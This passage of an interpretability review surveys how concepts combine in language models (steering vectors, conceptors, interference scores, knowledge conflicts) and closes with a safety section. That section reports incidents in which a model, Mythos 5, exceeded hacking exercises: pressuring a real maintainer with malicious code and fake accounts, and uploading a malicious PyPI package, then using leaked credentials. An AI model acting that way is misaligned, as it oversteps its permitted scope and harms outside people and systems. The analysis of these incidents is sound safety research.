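Ma and colleagues also tested 16 steering directions that other researchers had published for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer between 12 and 30. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

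| Formula | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Single effects left about 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. The results varied widely by subject, with a residual for single effects of 0.22 in engineering and 0.92 in chemistry. In five subjects, including law and physics, the formula with pairs predicted new combinations worse than the formula without them, which suggests that the formula with pairs had fitted quirks of the combinations used to build it.

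The larger residuals may be partly because steering adds something the model did not compute for the prompt. Removing active features weakens what is already there, while adding several directions can push the activation vector far from its usual range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this with a factor that shrinks as steering gets stronger, assuming that later layers process unusual activations less reliably. If each added direction makes the others less effective, their joint effect will differ from the sum of their separate effects.

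The response to steering may also involve thresholds. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that steering moves an activation from one stable region to another, for example from English to Chinese. If so, two directions that are each too weak to move an activation out of its region might do so together.

Ma and colleagues measured logits in the removal experiments but accuracy in the steering experiments, which probably contributes to the difference as well. Accuracy, like probability, can show a large interaction even when the effects on the logits add up exactly. The directions, layers and tasks also differed, so the gap between a residual of a few percent for removal and 64% for steering doesn't reliably measure how much less additive steering is.

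### Two cues in the same conversation

Concepts can also enter the model through the prompt, which avoids unusual interventions. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations with indirect cues about a user's race, gender or age, then asked for five film recommendations. They compared each conversation with a neutral one on the same topics. For conversations with two kinds of cue, they fitted the resulting change in the activation vector as a weighted sum of the changes from each cue alone:

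change from both ≈ α × (change from A) + β × (change from B)

If the effects added exactly, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across models and pairs of cues, the part of the change that the sum didn't capture was on average about 35% as long as the whole change.

The effect on the recommendations was less additive. Yan and colleagues measured how far the plot descriptions of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral conversation. With both cues, the difference was 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the differences from each cue alone. They leave open whether the shortfall comes from the part of the activation that the sum did not capture, from later layers, or from both. The format of the task may also contribute, because two cues that would each replace three films alone cannot together replace six in a list of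 five.

Some cues also interacted. In Llama-3-8B, cues that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films stereotypically associated with race by 26 percentage points when other cues suggested a woman, but only 10 points when they suggested a man. Few such interactions remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and they differed between models.

### Sums of steering vectors

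Many researchers have tried to give a model several traits at once by adding a steering vector for each. This method may work poorly simply because the vectors point in overlapping directions, even if the effects don't interact. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" at one layer, and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". With vectors of equal length, this overlap would reduce "concise" and "expert" to 55% of their intended strength and raise "casual" and "empathetic" to 146%.

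Unequal lengths make the problem worse. If the "expert" vector were three times as long as the "concise" one, the strength of "concise" would be 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, so adding both vectors would push the model away from conciseness. The separate effects would still predict this outcome exactly, because the "expert" vector alone would lower conciseness by 1.35.

A steering vector can also contain traces of unintended concepts. In artificial data where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew a feature's true direction, the estimated vector tended to match that direction more closely when the examples with and without the feature were better separated (a rank correlation of 0.91). Adding several poorly estimated vectors would also add their unintended parts together.

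In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of vectors for 19 traits, such as humorous and sarcastic, in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at the same layer and at the highest strength they used for single traits. A second language model rated each trait from 0 to 100. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed close to the level they reached alone. In 67, one trait dominated, and in 40, both fell by more than 20 points.

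In all 40 of these failures, neither trait was strong in the model without steering. This is partly expected, because a trait that the model already shows does not depend on its vector. The two vectors together also push the activation further than either alone, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare their effect with that of random vectors of the same size. The failures may therefore reflect excessive steering as well as interactions between particular traits.

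Adding more vectors generally makes the problem harder. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined up to four writing styles in two models. They tried making the vectors perpendicular before adding them, adding each at a different layer, and averaging them in two ways. With every method, the styles weakened as the number of vectors grew, and stronger steering made the text less coherent.

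In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about adding vectors. In their account, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) had little success summing several vectors at one layer, while Stolfo and colleagues (2025) successfully combined two instructions at separate layers. *SYNC* (2026) also concludes that separate layers work better because the vectors interfere with each other less. Kang and colleagues argue that the results depend on choosing a suitable layer and strength for each vector, and on how much the vectors overlap.

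One study used steering vectors to make four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answer English questions briefly in another language, adding the vector for each concept at a separate layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the language vector was added at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. The score combined the share of answers in the right language, the reduction in length and the relevance of the answers, and a low value on any one lowered it sharply. Even with separate layers, steering generally scored below a prompt that asked for a short answer in the target language, and the results varied between languages.

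Kang and colleagues attribute the variation to a slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors. This overlap was larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length. It also appeared mainly in late layers, after those where the researchers added the vectors, so it is a less direct explanation. The comparison with prompting shows whether steering is useful, but a test of additivity would have to compare the effect of adding both vectors with the effects of adding each one alone.

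### Replacing directions with subspaces

A single direction may leave out much of a concept. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, instead use a conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions in which a concept's examples have large activations and shrinks the rest. For each principal direction of these activations, the share it keeps is:

share kept = s / (s + 1/α²)

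Here s is the average squared activation along that direction, and the researchers choose α. A larger α keeps more directions. To steer, they multiply the model's activation vector by the conceptor, and sometimes mix the result with the original vector. They trained each conceptor on both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences, so it steers towards expressing sentiment in general rather than towards positive sentiment.

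Conceptors can be combined with "not" and "and". If two conceptors have the same principal directions and keep shares p and q of one of them, the rules are:

not p = 1 − p

p and q = 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1)

| Direction | Kept by A | Kept by B | A and B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both concepts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Mainly A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Mainly B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

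Combining two concepts with "and" keeps only what their subspaces share. If the subspaces barely overlap, "and" leaves almost nothing to steer with, while "not" can remove one concept and leave the other nearly intact. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured overlap on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. They tested two pairs of concepts on Gemma-2-2B, with 300 multiple-choice questions per pair. Each question had one option that matched both concepts, one for each concept alone and a neutral one. The table shows how steering changed the average probability of these options.

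| | Politics and sentiment | Abortion and LGBTQ rights |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| "And": option matching both | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| "And not": option for the concept kept | Sentiment: 0.27 → 0.33 | Abortion: 0.20 → 0.27 |
| "And not": option for the concept removed | Politics: almost unchanged | LGBTQ rights: 0.31 → 0.22 |

The researchers conclude that combining concepts with "and" works only when the concepts are related. Their geometric argument is sound, but the probability of the option matching both concepts rose by about the same amount for the two pairs they tested. For politics and sentiment, however, the model did not choose that option more often. The evidence for a general rule is limited, because it comes from two pairs in one small model, with the best settings for each method.

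Mixing a conceptor's output with the original activation also produced degenerate text less often than adding a vector did. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found degenerate text in 13% of the settings they tried with mixing, compared with 30% and 58% for two ways of adding a vector. Replacing the activation entirely with the conceptor's output steered more strongly, but 38% of settings produced degenerate text.

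The "and" of two conceptors is different from a feature that activates when two concepts occur together. A network can combine concepts whose directions are at right angles, so the conceptor for "politics and sentiment" could be almost empty even when the model has computed the combination.

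## Can conflicts and blends be detected before the model answers?

When the separate effects of two concepts do not predict their joint effect, the cause may be interference, a conflict or a blend. Interference is a misreading caused by overlapping directions. In a conflict, the model may read both concepts correctly, but they favour outputs that cannot both be right. A blend is a new representation with properties that neither concept has alone.

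Each should leave a different trace in the activation vector. To compare them, one can split the vector into a part for each concept and a remainder r:

h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + r

| | Directions v₁ and v₂ | Remainder r | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Overlap | Can be zero | A later layer misreads a concept and acts on the error |
| Conflict | Can be at right angles | Can be zero | Each concept raises the score of a different answer |
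| Blend | Can be at right angles | Carries a property that neither concept has | The output reflects the new property |

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital of France. The model's memory adds 4 points to the score for "Paris", and the prompt adds 4.5 to the score for "Lyon". If these are the only candidates, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.62. Close scores don't prove a conflict, because a model that knows little about a country might also give two cities similar scores. Better evidence would be probes finding strong support for both answers, each from a different source. If later layers suppress one answer, the conflict may disappear from the final scores but remain readable in an earlier layer.

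A model might also have a feature for the disagreement itself. If the model's memory and the prompt can each support either "Paris" or "Lyon", they disagree when exactly one of them supports "Lyon". This is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot identify perfectly from a vector that only stores the two answers separately. A linear probe that detected disagreement across many questions and answers would therefore be evidence that the model had combined the remembered answer with the prompt's, provided the probe didn't rely on cues such as odd wording.

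### Emergent properties and the pet fish

Psychologists have studied blends in people for decades, often with the example of a pet fish. A goldfish is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish. In *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, Coecke and Lewis (2015) show that this effect doesn't require a new property. They describe each concept with a list of invented attribute weights and multiply the weights for "pet" by those for "fish":

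| Attribute | Pet (as an adjective) | Fish | Product | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cared for | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Vicious | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fluffy | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Lives in the sea | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in a house | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the attribute weights for "pet" and "fish" gives a vector whose cosine with "goldfish" is 0.94, compared with 0.73 for "pet" alone and 0.60 for "fish" alone. Multiplication removes fluffiness and the sea, which makes the result more like a goldfish. But it can't add an attribute that has zero weight in either list, so a rise in typicality is not evidence of a blend.

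An emergent property is one that people attribute to the combination but to neither part. *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts* gives the example of living in tanks, which is arguably typical of pet fish but not of pets or fish in general. Combinations can also lose properties of their parts. *Mental Wormholes and the Inner Workings of Creative Thought* (2015) points out that a kitchen island is not surrounded by water.

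Emergent properties are less common than these examples suggest. *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) reviews a study in which people rated how important various attributes were for two concepts and for their combination. An attribute counted as emergent if people rated it above the midpoint of the scale for the combination but below it for each concept alone. Of 174 attributes, only 3 met this standard for both word orders, such as "birds which are pets" and "pets which are birds", and 11 met it for at least one.

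Most of these attributes came from remembered examples. People say that pet birds talk because they know about parrots, not because they can work it out from the concepts "pet" and "bird". Hampton contrasts this with cases in which people resolve a conflict between the concepts, which can lead to a blend. For example, someone who imagines a pet skunk may conclude that it has had surgery to stop it from stinking up the house. In another study that Hampton describes, people rated the personality of social types, such as a feminist bank teller. The rating for the combination fell outside the range of its two parts in 33% of cases when the parts seemed to clash and in 23% when they fitted together. Some of these cases may be ordinary variation in ratings, since the figure was high even for pairs without a clash.

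Hampton's standard is too weak for a neural network, because two concepts can meet it through separate effects. Suppose "pet" raises the reading for "lives in a tank" by 0.3, "fish" raises it by 0.4, and a later layer responds when the reading exceeds 0.5. The layer would respond only when both concepts are present, even though their effects just add up to 0.7. For a blend, the reading itself should show an interaction in the two-by-two test. The new property should also remain after researchers subtract the components along the directions for "pet" and "fish", and later layers should use it. A familiar pair such as "pet fish" is a poor test case because the model, like Hampton's participants, might recall goldfish instead of combining the concepts.

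### Predicting interference from angles

Interference is the easiest of the three to predict because it depends on the angles between concepts' directions, and researchers can measure each direction separately. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these angles to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. Their starting point is that noise makes concepts with similar directions easy to confuse.

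Their compositional interference score adds up how much each concept overlaps with the others, takes the highest total and divides it by the number of concepts:

score = highest sum of |cosines| for any one concept / number of concepts

For example, suppose a command combines "jump", "left" and "twice", with these cosines between their vectors:

| | Jump | Left | Twice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
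| Jump | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Left | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Twice | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |

The highest sum is 0.8, so the score is 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27. For two concepts, the score is half the absolute cosine, so "left" and "twice" alone would score 0.25. The score is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other. Because the formula uses absolute values, opposite directions count as much as similar ones.

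Lu and colleagues subtract an average from each vector before computing the cosines. Activation vectors tend to cluster by features of the prompt, such as its format or task type, and this clustering can hide the differences between concepts. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the 10 reflects a shared prompt format, have a cosine of 0.99. If the cluster's average is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is zero.

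For two-step questions, the correlation between the score and correct answers was −0.210 with this subtraction and +0.178 without it. The sign changed because clusters of questions differed in their typical scores and difficulty. Within each cluster, questions with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy, but pooling the clusters hid this pattern. The prediction therefore depends on how researchers define the clusters. Lu and colleagues identified them by inspecting plots for their main model and used an automatic clustering method for the other models.

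### Tests on artificial commands

Lu and colleagues first tested the score on SCAN, an artificial language in which commands such as "jump twice" stand for sequences of actions. They trained small transformers, with widths of 8 to 64, from scratch on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands, keeping the total number of training examples the same. They represented each word by its average activation vector across commands and tested the models on new commands.

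Commands with higher scores were generally harder. The correlation between score and correctness was strongest, at −0.28, in a model of width 12 that was trained on 4% of the commands and answered 70% of the test commands correctly. The pattern mostly persisted among commands of the same length. In 11 of 13 settings, the score correlated more strongly with correctness than word frequency or co-occurrence did.

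In another experiment, Lu and colleagues tested how much of the prediction is specific to one model's geometry. They compared 75 models that had the same training data but different random starting weights. For each model, they ranked all 75 sets of scores by how well the scores predicted that model's failures. On average, a model's own scores ranked 42nd from the worst, compared with the 38th expected if they had no advantage. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so scores from another model often worked about as well. Much of what the score measures may therefore be a difficulty that all the models share.

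### Tests on two-step questions

The tests on pretrained models included two-step questions, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" Lu and colleagues used only questions for which the model answered each step correctly when asked separately, so its failures on the full questions are examples of the compositionality gap. They took one vector from a prompt about the author of *1984* and another from a prompt about George Orwell's birth year, then computed the score from the angle between the two vectors.

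They ranked the questions from highest to lowest score and measured how well this ranking put failures first. A random ranking would get a value close to the model's failure rate, and a perfect one would get 1.

| Model | Failure rate | Quality of the ranking | Correlation with correctness, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
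| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

When Lu and colleagues sorted the questions for Llama-3.2-3B into bins by score, the correlation between score and average accuracy was −0.855. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between individual questions. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.210, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness. The score can help developers choose which groups of questions to test, but it would be a poor predictor of whether the model will get a particular question wrong.

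Researchers also have to know the intermediate answer to compute the score, because one of the prompts names George Orwell. They do not have to run the full question, which is useful when there are too many combinations to test. But this means they cannot use the score to tell what happens in a particular run.

### Facts in other languages

To answer a factual question in Spanish, a model may combine a representation of the fact with one of the language. Lu and colleagues took the vector for each fact from an English prompt and represented each language by the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text in that language. Their score measured the overlap between the fact's vector and those directions, without translating the question.

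In Llama-3.2-3B, ranking questions by score identified failures better than chance in all ten languages tested. The gain was largest for Dutch (0.419, against a failure rate of 0.219) and smallest for Korean (0.769, against 0.710). In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking was better than chance for 19 of the 20 model-language pairs, and 18 of those 19 results were statistically significant.

The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, where the ranking scored 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Qwen may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese because its training data included a lot of Chinese. The model would then have no English-based fact to combine with a separate representation of the language, so the angle between them would not matter. If this explanation is correct, the score works only where a model combines the concepts the researchers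 chose.

Lu and colleagues measured the angles between concept vectors but didn't change them, so their results don't show that overlap causes the errors. The model may have seen few training contexts that required it to tell two concepts apart, and this could separately cause both the similar vectors and the errors. Researchers could test whether overlap causes the errors by increasing the angle between two concept vectors during a run, keeping their strengths unchanged, and checking whether accuracy improves.

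### Comparing a combination with its parts

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, use a measure that does require examples of the combination. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation. For example, doubling preserves addition because doubling 3 + 4 gives the same result as doubling 3 and 4 separately and then adding. An and Du ask whether a network's activation vectors preserve the way words combine. If they do, the same rule should predict the vectors for "jump twice" and "walk twice" from the vectors of their parts.

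They train a small operator, written ⋆, to make this prediction and measure how far it is from the network's own vector:

homomorphism error = average squared distance between vector(jump twice) and vector(jump) ⋆ vector(twice)

An and Du trained small transformers on commands similar to those in SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As the number of these words increased, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new, longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve based on the error explained 73% of the variation in average accuracy across noise levels. This doesn't show that the error lowers accuracy, since the extra words could have affected both.

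They therefore trained models with a penalty on the homomorphism error. The penalty reduced the error and improved accuracy on new commands (p = 0.023). Unlike Lu and colleagues' experiments, this one changed the network's representations and measured the effect on behaviour.

What the penalty changed is less clear, because of how An and Du define the vector for a combination:

vector(jump twice) = ½ · (vector at "jump" + vector at "twice")

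During training with the penalty, the operator receives both vectors on the right, so it could reproduce their average exactly even if the network had computed nothing from the pair. The network could also reduce the squared error by shortening all its activation vectors. The improvement in accuracy is evidence that the penalty helps, but not that these models contain a combined feature for "jump twice".

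### Conflicts between a prompt and memory

Most research on conflict inside language models concerns facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict: a prompt can contradict what the model learned in training, parts of the prompt can contradict each other, and the model's memory can be inconsistent, so its answer depends on the question's wording.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, studied conflicts between prompt and memory in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They asked each model a question, then asked it again with a statement that contradicted the model's answer. Some questions were about capitals or Olympic winners. Others were programming tasks, where the second prompt claimed that a function the model had used was deprecated, meaning programmers should no longer use it.

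At each layer, Bae and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer followed the model's memory or the prompt. When they trained and tested on the same kind of task, accuracy rose towards the later layers. When they trained on factual questions and tested on code, accuracy stayed close to 50% overall. It peaked at 80.65% in the 8-billion-parameter model, where layers 18 to 21 did best. That peak is the highest of many results across layers and models, so it overstates how well the probe transfers.

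The probe's labels record which source the answer followed, so the probe predicts that outcome and doesn't detect the conflict itself. It also uses the activation vector for the first generated token, which in late layers may already contain part of the answer. High accuracy in those layers could mean that the conflict has already been resolved.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, provide better evidence about timing. They compared a plain question, such as one about the capital of France, with the same question preceded by a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They used only cases in which the model answered correctly without the statement and followed it when it was included. At the last token of the prompt, they found the layer where the average vectors for the two versions differed most in direction. They excluded the final layer, where the difference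 reflected an answer already chosen. The difference between the averages at the selected layer gave a steering direction from "Lyon" towards "Paris".

Adding this direction at that one layer and token made four models rely more on memory, and subtracting it made them rely more on the prompt. The table shows the shares of responses that contained only the remembered answer or only the prompt's answer, on a set of questions with altered passages.

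| Model | Remembered answer: unsteered → steered towards memory | Answer from prompt: unsteered → steered towards prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Control directions from random splits of the data had almost no effect. Since steering can change which source the answer follows, that choice is often not yet fixed at this layer, before the model produces its first word. In some examples, intermediate steering strengths gave mixed or hesitant answers. An answer that mentions both Paris and Lyon is not a blend, because every property it has came from at least one of the sources.

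The direction still isn't a detector of conflict. It comes from comparing prompts that include a passage with prompts that don't, so it may partly represent whether a passage is present. Lou and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with passages that agreed with the model's memory or were irrelevant, and the direction from conflicting passages steered the model most strongly. But in every conflicting example used to find the direction, the model had followed the prompt over its memory. A feature for conflict would have to be active whichever source the model follows and inactive when the two agree.

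Probes for truth, such as those Marks used on LLaMA-2-13B, give indirect evidence that models detect disagreement early. To judge whether a statement is true, a model has to compare it with what it learned in training, and Marks's probes could read the result before the model answered. If a similar feature is active after "The capital of France is Lyon", the model has detected that the prompt contradicts its training. Marks didn't follow the statements with questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether this signal affects which of the two the model uses to answer.

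### Conflicts within a model's memory

Conflicts within a model's own memory may leave less time for detection. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied four language models that had learned inconsistent information about the same subject. The conflicts often arose and were resolved in the final layers. The researchers' interventions worked much less well for real people and places than for invented ones, so the finding may not apply to ordinary conflicts.

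They also found no attention heads that resolve such conflicts in general. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for conflicts between prompt and memory. Half of the most influential "context" heads had the opposite effect when the type of conflicting text changed, which counts against earlier proposals that some heads always promote the prompt and others always promote memory. What a head does depends on the activations it receives from earlier layers, which is an interaction in the sense of the two-by-two test. A monitor that watched a fixed set of heads would therefore misread some conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* also cites earlier evidence that the combined effect of several interventions on such conflicts is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

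### Conflicts between an image and prior knowledge

Models that reason in writing give researchers more chances to observe a conflict. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can process images and write long chains of reasoning. Each input contained one contradiction, either between the image and the model's prior knowledge, between the image and the text, or between the text and prior knowledge. For example, a photograph of a blue banana would contradict what a model has learned about bananas.

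A model given a contradictory input may not consider both sides. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish an objective conflict, which exists in the input, from an effective conflict, which influences the reasoning. To find effective conflicts, they had a language model mark the parts of each written reasoning chain that showed one. When an image contradicted prior knowledge, effective conflicts appeared in 64%, 60% and 89% of the chains from the three models.

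They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activation vector at each token. In the two models with 7 billion parameters, the probes worked best in layers 15 to 22. In the model with 11 billion parameters, they remained highly accurate as late as layer 39. When each marked span was scored by its highest reading, linear probes ranked conflicts between image and prior knowledge above other cases 93 to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual tokens were much harder to classify. In one set of results, the probe classified 67% of the tokens in these conflicts as having no conflict.

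Because the labels come from the written reasoning, the probes show that a model represents a conflict while writing about it, but not that the conflict could be detected earlier. The probes may also distinguish the types of conflict partly by the type of input. In two of the models, they correctly identified every reasoning chain with a contradiction between text and prior knowledge, but these examples, unlike the other two groups, were not visual.

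Tang and colleagues tried to reduce the conflicts by steering the model towards the more reliable source. They also tried using the probe to choose among the model's most likely next tokens, preferring those the probe associated with no conflict. The table shows the conflict rate for one of the smaller models, R1-Onevision.

| Contradiction between | No intervention | Steering | Choosing tokens with the probe |
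|---|---|---|---|
| Image and prior knowledge | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Image and text | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Text and prior knowledge | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Steering reduced the rate for one type of conflict and increased it for the other two. Using the probe to choose tokens worked better, but this method changes what the model writes without changing the activation that the probe reads. Its success doesn't show that the conflict feature causes the model's errors.

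It was also much easier to push a model towards the more reliable source than towards the other one. The more reliable source was the image when it contradicted text or prior knowledge, and prior knowledge when it contradicted text. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in tendency to rely on some sources more than others. If so, one side may have an advantage before the conflict appears in the reasoning.

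### Little direct evidence for blends

Evidence that language models form blends is thin. Adding steering vectors for two traits can change a model's style, but researchers usually measure how strongly each trait appears, not whether the pair produces a third property. *BILLY* (2025) merges vectors for several personas to make a model's writing more creative. One example answer compares goldfish and guppies, with separate points about their beauty, behaviour and potential as story characters. Each of these points could come from a single persona. To show a blend, an answer would need an idea that none of the personas produces alone, even with stronger steering.

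The closest result so far may be from Koromilas and colleagues, who got GPT-2 small to name the Keystone pipeline by adding directions for "Canada" and "oil". The pipeline is more specific than either concept, but the model could have recalled it as people recall parrots when they think of pet birds.

Models might be able to report a blend themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers add the vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Some models do so in a moderate share of cases, with no false alarms in the standard version of the test. In another experiment, on Gemma3-27B, researchers injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected individually, it detected both versions 23% of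 the time. A detector that depended on a single direction could respond to at most one of them, so detection must involve more than a single direction. However, the experiment did not test whether two concepts together produced something new, only whether the model detected an injection.

A more direct test would move gradually from one concept vector to the other and look for a property that peaks in between. If p is the direction for "lives in a tank" and t runs from 0 to 1, the reading at the layer of the injection is:

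reading = (1 − t)·(v₁·p) + t·(v₂·p)

This is a straight line, so the reading can never be higher in the middle than at both ends. If the property does peak in the middle in a later layer, the network must have produced the peak after the injection. But a model could produce a peak without any blend by rescaling its activation vectors. Halfway between two directions at right angles, the mixture is only 0.71 times as long as either one. If the readings at the ends are 0.3 and 0.4, the reading in the middle is 0.35, but stretching the mixture back to full length raises it to 0.49.

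If a model represents the months in a circle, a mixture of January and March points towards February, which can produce another false positive. Researchers would therefore need to show that the new property doesn't already lie along the mixed vector. They would also need to test unfamiliar pairs of concepts. If a model with injected vectors for "pet" and "skunk" began to represent surgery, and removing only that representation changed its answer, that would be better evidence of a blend than if it represented a tank after injections of "pet" and "fish".

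## What follows for safety methods that read or edit a model's internals?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and attacked an unrelated open-source project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. When researchers later asked the model about such attacks, it often answered that they would harm real people. The model could therefore represent the harm, but its behaviour doesn't show what happened to that concept during the task.

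### Three explanations for the same attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

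With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary also contained a section telling it not to. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

These results fit at least three explanations, each of which calls for a different remedy:

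| "Harm" during the task | What researchers would find inside the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | "Harm" is readable when the model answers the question, but not while it works | Get the model to consider harm during long tasks |
| Active, but not combined with the plan | "Harm" and the plan are readable, but no later layer uses a feature for "this plan harms a real person" | Train the model to connect its own actions with their consequences |
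| Combined with the plan, but overridden | The combined feature is active and makes an attack less likely, but the drive to finish the task outweighs it | Change which of the two takes priority |

A probe could test the first explanation, but researchers would have to intervene to tell the other two apart. They could record the combined feature while the model answers the question, then remove it from a run where the model is working. If the model had combined harm with its plan and overridden the result, removing the feature should make an attack even more likely. If it had never combined them, there would be nothing to remove, but inserting the combined feature might stop the attack when adding "harm" alone did not.

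The attack rate would be a poor measure for this test because it could not rise further than it did with 16 additions, when Mythos 5 attacked in every run. The difference between the log-probabilities of continuing and stopping could still change. As a control, researchers would also need to insert a feature of the same size for a harmless plan.

This design is an illustration. Järviniemi and colleagues relied mainly on behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, and they note that a model's self-reports are hard to verify.

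### Internal evidence from a similar incident

Anthropic also examined the same model's internals in another incident. A company had built a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

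Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a paragraph describing what the vector represents. For 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't suggest this. Anthropic considers the result inconclusive because these descriptions can contain invented details. The absence of this signal in the other 190 actions also doesn't prove that the concept of a real environment was inactive.

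Editing the text provides clearer evidence. Just before the model committed to the upload, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The concept "real" was active enough to appear in the reasoning but didn't change the action. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it failed to notice the evidence. One line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet stopped the original attack, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

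The model also responded less to a reminder of the task's scope as it took more turns of its own:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the text three turns later, so an internal test could show why it had less effect. If a feature for "out of scope" was still as strong, something else had begun to outweigh it. If the feature had faded, the model was no longer using the reminder, and repeating it might be enough.

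In its general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. This fits the explanation that the model overrides its concept of harm. But nearly all the text in a hacking exercise is about breaking into systems, so a feature for transgression could be active because of the subject matter. The feature's activity would support the explanation only if it differed between forbidden attacks and those the exercise requires.

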